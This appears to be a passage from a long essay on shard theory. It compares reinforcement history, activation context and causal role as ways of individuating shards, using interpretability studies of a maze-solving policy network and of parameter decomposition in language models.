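Researchers have begun to estimate such effects in neural networks. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows the influence of single moments of experience through later rounds of training. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some moments looked harmful in the short run but helped in the long run. The estimates were better than those from a simpler method, but on two simulated robots their correlation with the measured effects of removing data and retraining was only about 0.2. That test covered just two rounds. The estimates are too inaccurate to use for assigning computations to shards.

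Better estimates alone would not tell shards apart, because these methods measure an event's influence on a target the researcher has chosen. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which introduced such methods for agents that learn while acting, uses the agent's expected reward as one target. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) scores each of a language model's answers by whether its gradient points the same way as the average gradient from a set of approved answers. To trace the history of juice-seeking, a researcher would first have to choose juice-seeking as the target. If juice-seeking were really two shards, the method would produce one combined history for both.

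### Abilities older than any reward

The history criterion is also hard to apply to computations that reward didn't produce. A language model usually learns from reward only after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. By then it may already have circuits for French, arithmetic and flattery. If reward later makes flattery more frequent, the reinforcement events explain the increase but not why the circuit exists.

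How much this matters depends on what reward adds. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether reward mainly brings out abilities already present or creates new ones. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found evidence for both in controlled experiments on generating sequences. Models trained with sparse rewards could not get past the limits of what they had learned before, but with a sufficiently dense and accurate reward, they learned behaviour that the original model had almost no chance of producing. The criterion therefore best fits training methods in which an agent learns everything from reward, as the simulated car nearly did, apart from having a teacher.

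A defender could count pretraining as part of the history, and the mathematics makes this fairly natural. Supervised learning raises the log-probability of a given answer, as the policy-gradient update does when the advantage A is 1, except that the answer comes from the data instead of the model. Every passage of text would then be a reinforcement event. But a passage about juice also teaches spelling, grammar and facts about oranges, and no reward singles out the part about juice. Grouping millions of passages by similarity would again require choosing a threshold or a dictionary size.

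Alternatively, one could say that a shard consists only of what reward added. In a pretrained model, the juice-shard might then be only a slightly stronger connection between two circuits formed in pretraining, one that recognizes juice and one that plans how to get it. This keeps the definition intact, but the shard would contain very little of the computation that gets the juice.

### The same weights with a different past

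Suppose two agents each have a connection from a sweetness detector to reaching, with a starting weight of zero. In the first agent, juice adds 0.3 to the weight and biscuits add 0.1. In the second, the amounts are reversed, so both weights end at 0.4. If all their other weights match too, the agents will behave identically, even after the same ablation, and under the simple update above they will learn identically from any future reward. The history criterion could still assign them different shards. The problem is worse for a copied network, which has the same weights as the original but has never received a reward itself.

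Distinguishing things by their history alone can be reasonable. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from, and biologists classify animals by descent even when unrelated species look alike. A shard theorist could say that a copied network inherits its original's history. But shards are supposed to explain what an agent does, and a difference in history can't help explain that if it makes no difference to anything the agent would do.

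Another problem is that someone who has only the weights cannot apply the criterion, because different histories could have produced the same weights. They would need a record of training, and might need to rerun parts of training to settle what each event caused. A more modest claim avoids both problems. On this view, history is useful evidence about which shards to expect, because similar rewards tend to build computations that belong together, but something in the finished network has to make them separate shards.

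## Can the contexts that activate a shard tell it apart from others?

The contexts that activate a computation are easier to examine than its history, because a researcher can observe them in the finished network. A criterion based on these contexts assigns two computations to the same shard if and only if they are active on the same occasions. Because this criterion ignores how a computation originated, it also covers copied networks and abilities that a language model acquired in pretraining.

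Pope and Turner say that whether a shard activates depends on its circuit's internal inputs, so an empty pouch can activate the juice-shard if it looks full. They also say that shards are most active in situations where past rewards strengthened them. A baby that always drank its juice in the kitchen should then want juice most in the kitchen.

Defining context internally helps when the outside situation isn't enough to identify the shard. In Pope and Turner's example, the same urge to eat a donut in the same situation could come from a donut-shard, a hedonic shard or a social shard. A donut-shard would presumably respond to the sight or thought of a donut, a hedonic shard to the expectation of pleasure, and a social shard to what other people are doing. If the person would ignore the donuts when nobody else was eating, the social shard is more likely to be the source. But all three inputs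 may be present at once, and then their presence doesn't show which one produced the urge.

### Ever finer contexts

A context can always be described in finer detail. The donut-shard might be active for glazed donuts and plain ones, in the morning and the afternoon, when the person is hungry and when they aren't. Ten yes/no distinctions of this kind give 1,024 contexts. Activations also usually vary by degree, down to the last decimal place, so a network almost never receives exactly the same internal inputs twice. Giving every distinct context its own shard would lead back to the lookup table.

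One solution is to ignore distinctions that make no difference to the computation, but this requires already knowing where the computation begins and ends. If a computation responds equally to glazed and plain donuts, the glaze isn't part of its context. But suppose one neuron responds to glazed donuts, another responds to plain ones, and both feed the urge to eat. We could treat them as one computation that is active for any donut, which gives one shard, or as two computations with different activation patterns, which gives two.

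The criterion can also merge computations that seem different. If a child encounters cake and music only at parties, the urge to eat cake and the urge to dance will always be active together. Someone could separate them by playing music when there is no cake. The number of shards therefore depends on whether we consider only occasions that have occurred or also those that someone could arrange.

### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

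The main direct test of shard theory put a network in situations that had not occurred in its training. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. During training, heading for the cheese was therefore nearly the same as heading for the top-right corner. In testing, the cheese could be anywhere, and the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes passed it by and headed for the corner.

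To find out what made the difference, Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the top-right block and the mouse had to choose between a route to the cheese and a route to the corner. They called the square where the two routes part the decision square. Three distances helped to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
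- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The greater each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. The researchers combined the three distances in a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability. Its predictions were correct in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was correct in 71.4%, so the regression removed about 38% of the errors made by that guess. No rule could remove all of them, because the network chooses its moves partly at random.

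Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. The regression is good evidence that context matters, but it doesn't divide the mazes into cheese contexts and corner contexts. Each extra step to the cheese slightly lowers the predicted probability that the network reaches it. There is no gap between the two kinds of context, so a researcher who wants to separate them has to choose a cut-off.

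The results partly support Pope and Turner's claim that shards are most active where past rewards strengthened them. Every reward had come from cheese near the corner, and the cheese's distance from the corner was the most useful predictor. Leaving it out reduced the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others reduced it by less than one percentage point. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give an example in a blog post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour to fetch cheese, but in another, where the cheese was farther from the corner, it wouldn't make a two-square detour.

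The team had also expected the mouse to seek cheese more when the decision square was near the corner, because such squares resemble the places where it had earned its rewards. But that distance by itself did not predict the mouse's choice. The position of the cheese affected the choice much more clearly than the position of the mouse, although both had been near the corner whenever the network earned a reward. Similarity to training is therefore not enough to predict how active a shard will be, because only some similarities matter.

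The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is surprising because the mouse can't walk through walls, so an agent that planned the shortest route would respond only to the number of steps. The team had predicted the effect from shard theory, reasoning that cheese activates cheese-seeking when it looks close. But straight-line distance is the least secure of the three predictors. When Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks, each trained with a different size of corner block, straight-line distance had no effect or the opposite effect in four of them. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

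### Eleven channels

Halfway through the network is a layer whose activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid laid out like a map of the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these maps and found 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese.

To test what these channels do, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect decisions largely through the cheese's location, but if they carried no other information, the 11% should have been close to zero.

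Another measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Replacing the cheese channels changed behaviour more than replacing the others, even when the cheese hadn't moved. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have selected channels with unusually large effects in general. The average also includes many squares where the cheese hardly matters, which hides big changes at a few important ones.

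The team could also steer the mouse by raising one activation in channel 55, which often drew it towards the corresponding part of the maze, even with no cheese there. They measured this using the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the shortest path to a target, which is the constant probability per move that would give the same chance of completing the path. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Because the probabilities multiply, this difference roughly doubles the chance of going directly to a target ten moves away, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

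Placing real cheese at the target worked even better, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the team had not found. But part of the gap might come from the edits, since raising one number per channel only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

### Subshards or inputs?

In the comments on the blog post, Turner wrote that the team had looked for shards and that he thought they had found them. He interpreted the network's goals as made up of subshards that can be manipulated separately, such as channels 55 and 42. Raising an activation in channel 88 had almost the same effect as raising one in channel 55, but channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Mini also found evidence that the rest of the network uses channels 55 and 42 very differently. Another reply from the team described each channel as a gate to a slightly different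 computation for pursuing cheese under slightly different conditions.

The activation criterion doesn't give a definite number of subshards. All 11 channels respond to cheese as it moves around the maze, which suggests one pattern, but the computations they feed seem to influence the mouse under different conditions, which suggests several. If channels 55 and 88 are similar enough to share a pattern, there are at most ten patterns. Mini and colleagues also used a subset of seven "effective" channels in some experiments. The original 11 were the channels in one layer of the network where a person could see the cheese's position, so a stricter observer or another layer could have given a different list.

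One commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the agent believes the cheese is. A member of the team replied that "motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the agent to a target, and that changing the agent's belief about the target's location changes part of that computation. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but Pope and Turner's account of context distinguishes a circuit from the inputs that activate it. The blog post suggests that the channels are inputs to goal-oriented circuits. If so, they belong to the context of a cheese-shard and are not parts of the shard itself, and all eleven could activate a single shard.

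A further experiment supports this interpretation. The team calculated a "cheese vector" for a maze by placing the mouse at the starting square and subtracting the layer's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations as the mouse moved through the maze made it much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the vector had almost no effect. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese at a particular place. On this account, subtracting the vector hides the cheese, while adding it changes little because the network already detects the cheese. If the vector had changed the strength of the agent's motivation to reach cheese, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to go there.

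The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. This again suggests that the vector acts on perception of a place rather than on a general desire for cheese. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese had different effects, so Grietzer's explanation is incomplete.

### Different activity in different layers

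If the middle channels are inputs, the shard should lie later in the network. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) investigated where cheese affects the same network. In mazes without walls, adding cheese changed the mouse's preferred moves mainly near the cheese. The study therefore predicted that information about the cheese would disappear from the later layers when the mouse was far from it.

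At every layer, a probe given enough activations could detect whether the maze contained cheese. Its accuracy was perfect in most layers and about 90% at the layer that produces the action scores. But in the later layers, adding cheese changed the activations most when the mouse was next to it, and much less when the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. The mouse's distance made little difference in the earlier layers.

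When the cheese-shard counts as active therefore depends on where in the network a researcher looks. In the middle of the network, activity depends on whether there is cheese anywhere in the maze. Closer to the output, it depends largely on whether the cheese is near the mouse. Pope and Turner define context as a circuit's inputs, but both places have inputs, so we could use the definition to choose between them only if we already knew where the cheese-shard began. The study is also correlational, and mazes without walls are very unlike those in training.

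The division between cheese and corner is hard to find at the last layer of maps. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) found channels there that correspond to directions of movement. High activity in channel 121 means "go up", and high activity in channel 73 means "go right". The study compared 1,000 mazes with cheese in the usual top-right block and 1,000 with cheese elsewhere. In all of them, the mouse was at a decision square and channel 121 was highly active. In the familiar mazes, the route to the cheese led up 99.5% of the time, and the mouse almost always went up. In the unfamiliar ones, the mouse still went up 95% of the time, although going up led to the cheese in only 39% of the mazes and towards the corner in the other 61%.

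Channel 121 also has a causal effect on the mouse's choices. When the cheese is in the bottom-right corner, going up is usually a mistake. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes of this kind raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

A commenter thought these results fit shard theory because several circuits respond to different contexts and the network combines their outputs into a decision. But the circuits differ in which direction they respond to, and the same channel is active whether "up" leads to cheese or to the corner. Someone who used activation patterns in this layer to count shards could end up with an up-shard and a right-shard.

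| Part of the network | What its activity follows | Shards that this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese channels in the middle | Where the cheese is | One for cheese, or up to eleven |
| Later layers | Whether the cheese is near the mouse | One for nearby cheese |
| Directional channels in the last layer of maps | Which way to go | One for each direction |

These rows needn't contradict one another, because a network can compute the cheese's location, factor in how near it is and then select a direction. But each stage has its own patterns of activation, and the criterion gives no reason to count shards at one stage rather than another.

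### The missing corner circuit

The researchers found much less about the other supposed goal, seeking the corner. Mini and colleagues located no circuit for it. Turner found a way to strengthen the tendency. He compared the network's activations in a maze with its activations in a copy where he had opened a path to the extreme top right. Adding the difference to the network's activations drew the mouse towards the corner, often in other mazes too. Subtracting it had almost no effect, and Turner didn't know why. The experiment didn't show which parts of the network normally produce corner-seeking.

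The corner may not be the right description of this goal. In some mazes, the mouse headed for a dead end some way below the corner and went to neither the corner nor the cheese. According to the blog post, a conflict between a corner-shard and a cheese-shard was "not quite" a reasonable description of the network, because the network's goals seemed richer than those two. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* found that in a maze with neither walls nor cheese, the mouse clearly favoured the corner only when it was near the edges. In the middle, it had no obvious preferred direction.

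In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) considered whether the corner might be a subgoal on the way to the cheese, which would make corner-seeking a subshard of one larger cheese-shard. They worked with a network from the same set and used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. In one maze, the network was sensitive to the area around the cheese, yet the mouse set off in the opposite direction, towards the corner, as one would expect if it had to go there first. But when they placed the mouse in the corner of another maze, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and towards the cheese with a probability of less than 10%. This is only weak evidence against the subgoal hypothesis, because each test used a single maze.

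### One cheese-shard, eleven subshards or a trade-off?

Turner argued that the network couldn't have learned only to go to the top-right region, because the cheese could be on any free square of the 5 × 5 block and a mouse that just arrived there might never touch it. He argued that the network also hadn't learned only to go to the cheese, since it often ignored cheese in other parts of the maze. He took this as evidence of several goals that are active in different situations.

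His argument counts against both of these simple goals, but it doesn't rule out a single policy that trades off distances. The mouse could have one circuit that scores each possible destination. Cheese and closeness to the top right would each raise the score, distance from the mouse would lower it, and the mouse would go to the place with the highest score. It would often go to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and distances would predict which.

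Most of the experiments inside the network would also give similar results for this agent. It would need a record of where the cheese was, so replacing that record would redirect the mouse, and erasing it would send the mouse to the next-best place. Turner also found that subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector made the mouse both ignore the cheese and head for the corner, as would happen if each vector changed a different term in one score.

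The evidence favours some separation between cheese-seeking and corner-seeking in the middle of the network. When Grietzer set channel 55 to zero, cheese-seeking weakened slightly and he noticed no other change in behaviour. By the last layer of maps, however, both tendencies use the same directional channels. The number of shards therefore depends on how we treat the shared parts, as in the five-part network with its shared movement planner. We could say that the mouse has a cheese-shard that includes the shared channels, or that it has only a cheese detector attached to a general-purpose navigator.

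Of the possible counts, 11 subshards has the least support. The 11 channels differ somewhat in their effects, but nobody has shown that each has its own activation context, and other parts of the network probably contribute to cheese-seeking too. To decide between a single cheese-shard and a single trade-off between cheese and corner, researchers would need to change how strongly the mouse pursues cheese without changing where the network represents the cheese as being. If the mouse still pursued the corner as strongly as before, they would have better evidence that the two pursuits have separate circuits.

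## Can causal role tell shards apart?

If causal role defines a shard, two parts belong to the same shard when they have the same effect on the agent's behaviour and a researcher can change them separately from the rest of the network. A researcher could test causal role by changing how strongly the mouse pursues cheese and seeing what else changes.

Shard theorists introduced shards to explain decisions, so this criterion is the closest of the three to the theory's purpose. It can also separate influences that are always active together. The child who meets cake and music only at parties always feels the urges to eat and to dance together, but the urges make different actions more likely, so they count as two shards.

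Whether two parts have the same effect on behaviour depends on how we describe the behaviour. Suppose that ablating one part stops the agent from reaching for juice on its left, and ablating another stops it from reaching for juice on its right. Both ablations reduce juice-seeking, but they affect different movements. Williams and colleagues point out that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a behaviour that someone wants to explain. A researcher who wants to explain juice-seeking will group the two parts together, while one who wants to explain reaching left will not.

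### Testing whether a part belongs

Philosophers of science have a test for whether something is part of a mechanism. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate it with a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, which other neurons pass on to the muscles. By the mutual manipulability test, which Craver proposed in 2007, a neuron belongs to the mechanism for backing up if it meets three conditions:

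- The neuron is part of the worm.
- Some change to the neuron's activity changes how the worm backs up.
- Some change to how the worm backs up changes the neuron's activity.

With a juice-seeking agent, a researcher could ablate a unit to see whether the agent still reaches for juice, and then show the agent juice to see whether the unit responds. Using both tests rules out components that would pass only one. A unit that only registers juice will respond to it, but ablating that unit won't affect the reaching. A constant in the last layer that makes moving more likely than waiting affects the reaching, but it stays the same whether or not there is any juice. The cheese channels in the maze network pass both tests.

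The third condition is controversial. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarizes an objection that Baumgartner and Casini raised in 2017. They argue that an ideal intervention must change the neuron's activity or the worm's backing up independently of the other, which is impossible because the activity is part of the backing up. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, also holds that the requirements on interventions make mutual manipulability impossible. Craver, Glennan and Povich reply that experimenters start the process from outside, by touching the worm's head. On their view, the neuron belongs to the mechanism because it lies on a causal path between the touch and the movement. Baumgartner and Casini argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that this revision fails to rescue the original idea.

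This dispute matters less for neural networks, because researchers can set the input, change any unit and read the output. A bigger problem is that mechanisms can share the parts that lie between input and output. In the five-part network, the object locator and the movement planner both lie between seeing juice and reaching it, and between seeing a friend and reaching the friend. The test correctly includes them in both mechanisms, but it doesn't show where one shard ends and the other begins. Craver and colleagues explicitly set aside how to individuate the entities that make up a mechanism.

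Some very odd parts also pass the mutual manipulability test. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) imagines dividing a neuron crosswise into four chunks. An incoming signal changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitters. This gets the causal order right, but quarter-neurons explain very little. Philosophers of mechanism say that an explanation should use a system's natural parts, such as membranes and channels. Franklin-Hall replies that this standard has not yet been worked out. Someone could cut a juice-shard into quarters too, and each quarter would pass the test.

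### When the effects don't add up

Ablation can also mislead researchers when a network has backup parts. Suppose that parts A and B both promote grabbing juice. Removing either one lowers the probability of grabbing by 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.60. The separate effects add up to only 0.10, so someone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

The formula that turns logits into probabilities might explain the difference. Suppose the agent has two options and normally grabs the juice 99.8% of the time. The gap between the two logits is then about 6.2, and removing either A or B lowers it by about 3.3. If removing both lowers it by twice that, the probability falls to about 40%, which is the drop of 0.60. A and B could therefore be contributing independently to the logits.

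If the agent normally grabs the juice 90% of the time, this explanation fails. Removing one part then narrows the gap by about 0.46, but removing both narrows it by about 3.04, more than three times the total expected if the parts contributed independently, so each part compensates for the loss of the other.

Even then, it is unclear whether A and B are two shards or one shard with a redundant part. They have the same effect on behaviour, which suggests one shard, but a researcher can remove either without the other, which suggests two. A person's two kidneys are a similar case, since either can do most of the work alone. We count two kidneys because they are separate pieces of tissue, but A and B have no comparable separation.

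Real networks also have parts whose separate effects don't sum to their joint effect. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in the web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a small language model that gave the closing bracket in "< u , v >" a probability of 0.547. Removing one small piece of the model's weights lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The separate drops add up to 0.69, which is more than the original probability.

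The effects do add up on a different scale, the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the bracket's probability and the probability of everything else. The separate drops are about 1.9 and 1.3, and the joint drop is about 3.2. Effects that add up don't prove that two pieces have separate circuits, however. These two look independent on the log-odds scale even though the piece in the earlier layer also feeds the pathway that activates the later one.

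### Removing pieces in any combination

Parameter decomposition addresses backups by considering combinations of removals from the network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. This method looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with each piece as simple as possible and as few as possible used on any input.

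For example, a network might use weights spread across several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues would treat these weights as one piece. Removing it should affect only the outputs that depend on the fact.

Testing the removal of every combination of pieces would take far too long, so the method uses gradients to estimate how much each piece matters. For each input, it keeps the pieces with the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known parts of three toy networks, one of which computed more functions than it had neurons.

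*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used a stricter test. A piece is unimportant for an input to the extent that it can be removed without changing the output. This must hold whether the piece is removed fully or partly, and whichever other unimportant pieces are removed with it. The method checks random combinations of these removals.

To see why the combinations matter, consider again the agent that can grab, greet or wait. Suppose its last layer receives input from a juice unit and a friend unit. Juice adds (2, 0, 0) to the three logits, and a friend adds (0, 2, 0). Someone could divide these weights into a lookup table with one piece for each situation:

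| Piece | What it adds if there is juice | What it adds if there is a friend |
|---|---|---|
| For juice alone | (2, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) |
| For a friend alone | (−1, −1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| For both | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Total | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

The pieces add up to the right weights, and one piece is enough in each situation. When juice and a friend are both present, the third piece alone gives the correct logits, (2, 2, 0), and so do all three pieces together. But the lookup table fails the test, because removing just the piece for when only a friend is present changes these logits to (3, 1, 0) and raises the probability of grabbing from 47% to 84%.

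The rule allows a division into one piece that links juice to grabbing and another that links friends to greeting. If there is no friend, the friend piece adds nothing, so removing it makes no difference. Braun and colleagues make the same argument about whole networks in the web version. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training example without looking inside the network, and each piece would give the right output on its own example. The rule excludes these pieces because they would interfere with one another in other combinations.

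This helps address the problem that a simple preference for few active pieces favoured the lookup table. But the rule still allows the division into a total and a difference, because those pieces also add up to the right weights. Whether the method chooses that division still depends on the preference for few active pieces, and therefore on how often juice and friends appear together. The method could therefore divide the same weights differently on different data.

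Backups can also produce a tie. If either A or B is enough on its own, the method can't treat both as unimportant, because removing them together would change the output. It could treat either one as important and the other as unimportant, and the rule doesn't determine which.

### Nearly 10,000 pieces

Testing random combinations of removals can miss the most damaging ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that some removals of supposedly unimportant pieces made a network's predictions worse than random. They therefore developed adversarial parameter decomposition, which searches for the most damaging combinations and trains the pieces to withstand them.

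They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each piece was a rank-one matrix, which measures how strongly its input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. They started with 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 stayed in use. The model needed about 205 of them at each position in a text.

To check for feature splitting, the team repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many pieces available. The number of pieces in use and the quality of the reconstruction stayed roughly the same. The team also tested transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what a layer computes. When they enlarged a transcoder's dictionary from about 4,000 items to about 32,000, 57.0% of the items in the smaller dictionary had more than one close match in the larger one. Between the smallest and largest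 parameter decompositions, the figure was 2.7%. The team concluded that their method does not suffer from feature splitting.

The steady number of pieces is good evidence for this conclusion, but the 2.7% is weaker evidence than it seems. Pieces from decompositions of different sizes were rarely similar, so few pieces could have had two close matches. The method could also find a steady number of pieces without finding the same pieces each time, just as two cartographers could each divide a country into 50 districts but draw different borders.

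Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by repeating the decomposition with different random seeds. For each piece in one run, they found the most similar piece in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for pieces before training. The match was better for the directions the pieces read from (0.52) and write to (0.48). Single-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained as usual to reproduce each layer's activations, but 0.44 when trained, like the pieces, to reproduce the model's final output. Training on the final output might therefore explain some of the disagreement between runs.

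The team doubts that one correct set of pieces must exist. A network might have many decompositions that are equally faithful to its computations, and they consider this faithfulness more important than agreement between runs. That is reasonable for understanding or editing a model. But two equally faithful decompositions with different pieces would be a serious problem for someone who wants to count shards.

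### How much damage should a decomposition withstand?

The decomposition also reproduces the model imperfectly. With all the pieces in place, it predicted almost as well as the original model. When the researchers kept only the pieces that the method marked as important at each position, it predicted about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training.

A longer search also found much more damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. The researchers measured the damage by the KL divergence between the original and damaged models' next-token probabilities, which is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. If the original model had been certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the damaged model gave that token a probability of about 44%, and a divergence of 25.3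 would mean a probability of less than one in 10 billion.

Some of this failure might be acceptable. Suppose 10,000 pieces are irrelevant to an input, but half raise a logit by 0.01 and half lower it by 0.01. Their effects cancel, but removing the half that lower the logit would raise it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition shouldn't have to withstand removals chosen so carefully to exploit noise. In the tests above, they therefore made the search use the same removals for every text in a batch.

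Braun and colleagues don't know how much robustness to require. In the web version, they suggest considering which removals researchers might realistically make and which inputs those researchers care about. Whether a piece counts as important would then depend partly on the researcher's purpose.

The size of a circuit also depends on how much robustness a researcher requires. After "The princess lost", the model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues found six pieces that were enough to produce this prediction. Some carried information about the princess's gender to the next word, and others made a pronoun more likely after "lost". With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But an adversary that could choose which of the other pieces to keep reduced it to less than 0.0005.

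When the team required the circuit to withstand such an adversary, it grew to 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 0.443. Many of the added pieces probably suppress other predictions. Whether they belong to the circuit depends on whether its job is only to produce "her" or to do so despite interference. The same question applies to a juice-shard, which might include only the computations that promote grabbing or also those that keep other urges from interfering.

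The corresponding circuit for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the princess circuit at the same positions. Their Jaccard index is 95/215, or about 0.44, so whether the two sets of pieces count as one circuit or two again depends on the merging threshold.

### From pieces to shards

These pieces are much smaller than anything shard theorists would call a value. One responds to the word "it", and others help to close brackets. Braun and colleagues found six in a single weight matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon. They edited one of the six so that the model would tend to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked but also had some effect on other predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects. The six pieces have similar roles, but researchers can edit one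 without the others, so the criterion again does not clearly determine whether they are one unit or six.

A single piece can also have more than one role. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some pieces seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether the input pointed in a piece's preferred direction or the opposite one. Rank-one pieces can still have this problem, so they added a penalty for pieces that the model needs often. The penalty is proportional to *s* × log₂(1 + *s*), where *s* is the number of times the model needs the piece in a batch. A piece needed eight times has a penalty of about 25, and splitting it into two pieces needed four times each lowers the total to about 19. The team chose this formula largely by trial and error, and a different penalty could split the pieces differently.

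To build larger units, the team grouped pieces that the model tends to need on the same inputs. Their rule weighs the benefit of having fewer groups against the cost of including pieces that a particular input doesn't need. A setting called α determines how much that cost matters. If the model needs two pieces equally often, the rule merges them when

α < *p* / (1 − *p*) × log₂(*k*) / 2

Here *p* is the probability that the model needs one piece when it needs the other, and *k* is the number of groups before the merger. If there are 10,000 groups and *p* is 0.8, the right-hand side is about 27, so the pieces merge if α is 20 but not if it is 30. The team did not tune α carefully, because they found most pieces interpretable without grouping them. Their rule also misses pieces that work together at different positions in a text.

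Grouping pieces in this way also brings back the activation criterion. The method uses causal tests to find the occasions on which the model needs each piece, then groups the pieces by those occasions. It could put the party-going child's urges to eat and to dance in one unit, even though they promote different actions. A rule based on causal role would have to compare the pieces' effects on the agent's decisions, and it would need its own standard for how similar those effects must be.

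The language model learned to predict text without any rewards, so the results don't show whether the pieces of an agent trained by reward would form larger, separable units. The maze network would be a good place to look for pieces that drive the pursuit of cheese but don't help detect it.

Parameter decomposition could also connect causal role with reinforcement history. Braun and colleagues suggest describing each training update by the pieces it creates, strengthens, weakens or modifies. In an agent trained by reward, this could show whether rewards for juice mostly strengthen the pieces that later make the agent seek juice.

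## What if the three criteria disagree?

Reinforcement history, activation context and causal role all pick out the same juice-shard in the baby example. They conflict in the four cases below, even if researchers know everything about the agent and its training.

### Four cases

In the first case, the two agents have identical weights, but one was trained mostly with juice and the other mostly with biscuits. They have different shards by the history criterion, but the same shards by the context and causal role criteria. The agents might still change differently at the next reward, because many training programs keep running averages of recent updates. But those averages are stored outside the network and mostly reflect the latest updates.

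Next, suppose a child has a single circuit for reaching towards a cup. Sugar strengthens it, and so does a parent's smile when the child drinks without spilling. As with the shared movement planner, by the history criterion the circuit belongs to two shards unless the rewards count as similar. But it has one set of triggers and one effect. If sugar added 0.6 to the strength of a connection and smiles added 0.4, the connection still has a single strength, with no separate part that came from sugar.

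An agent might also have two redundant circuits for grabbing visible juice. If the same rewards built both circuits and both respond to the same inputs, the history and context criteria count them as one shard. The causal role criterion is ambiguous here, as it is for other backup parts. It counts one shard if we go by the circuits' effect, and two if we go by what happens when each is removed separately. If the second circuit becomes active only when the first fails, the context criterion also counts two, although someone who only observed the undamaged network would never see the second circuit active.

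The last case is a circuit whose triggers widen during training. David Udell's August 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, describes how this could happen. A baby gets a lollipop into its mouth, and the reward strengthens a reaching circuit that responds to a bright red disk in the middle of the baby's view. If crying then happens to bring a lollipop close enough to see, the reward strengthens the crying too, and the two computations form a chain that responds to more situations. If a rustling wrapper and the word "sweets" later come to trigger the original reaching circuit, and it still does the same thing, then it is a different shard by context but the same one by history and causal role.

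| Case | Reinforcement history | Activation context | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights, different training | Different shards | Same shard | Same shard |
| One circuit, two kinds of reward | Two shards, unless the rewards are similar | One | One |
| Two redundant circuits | One | One, or two if one is a backup | One by effect, two by separate removal |
| One circuit with widening triggers | Same shard | Different shard | Same shard |

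We can't resolve these conflicts by dropping one unreliable criterion. History conflicts with the other two criteria for identical weights and for the cup circuit, context conflicts with the other two for widening triggers, and causal role gives both answers for redundant circuits.

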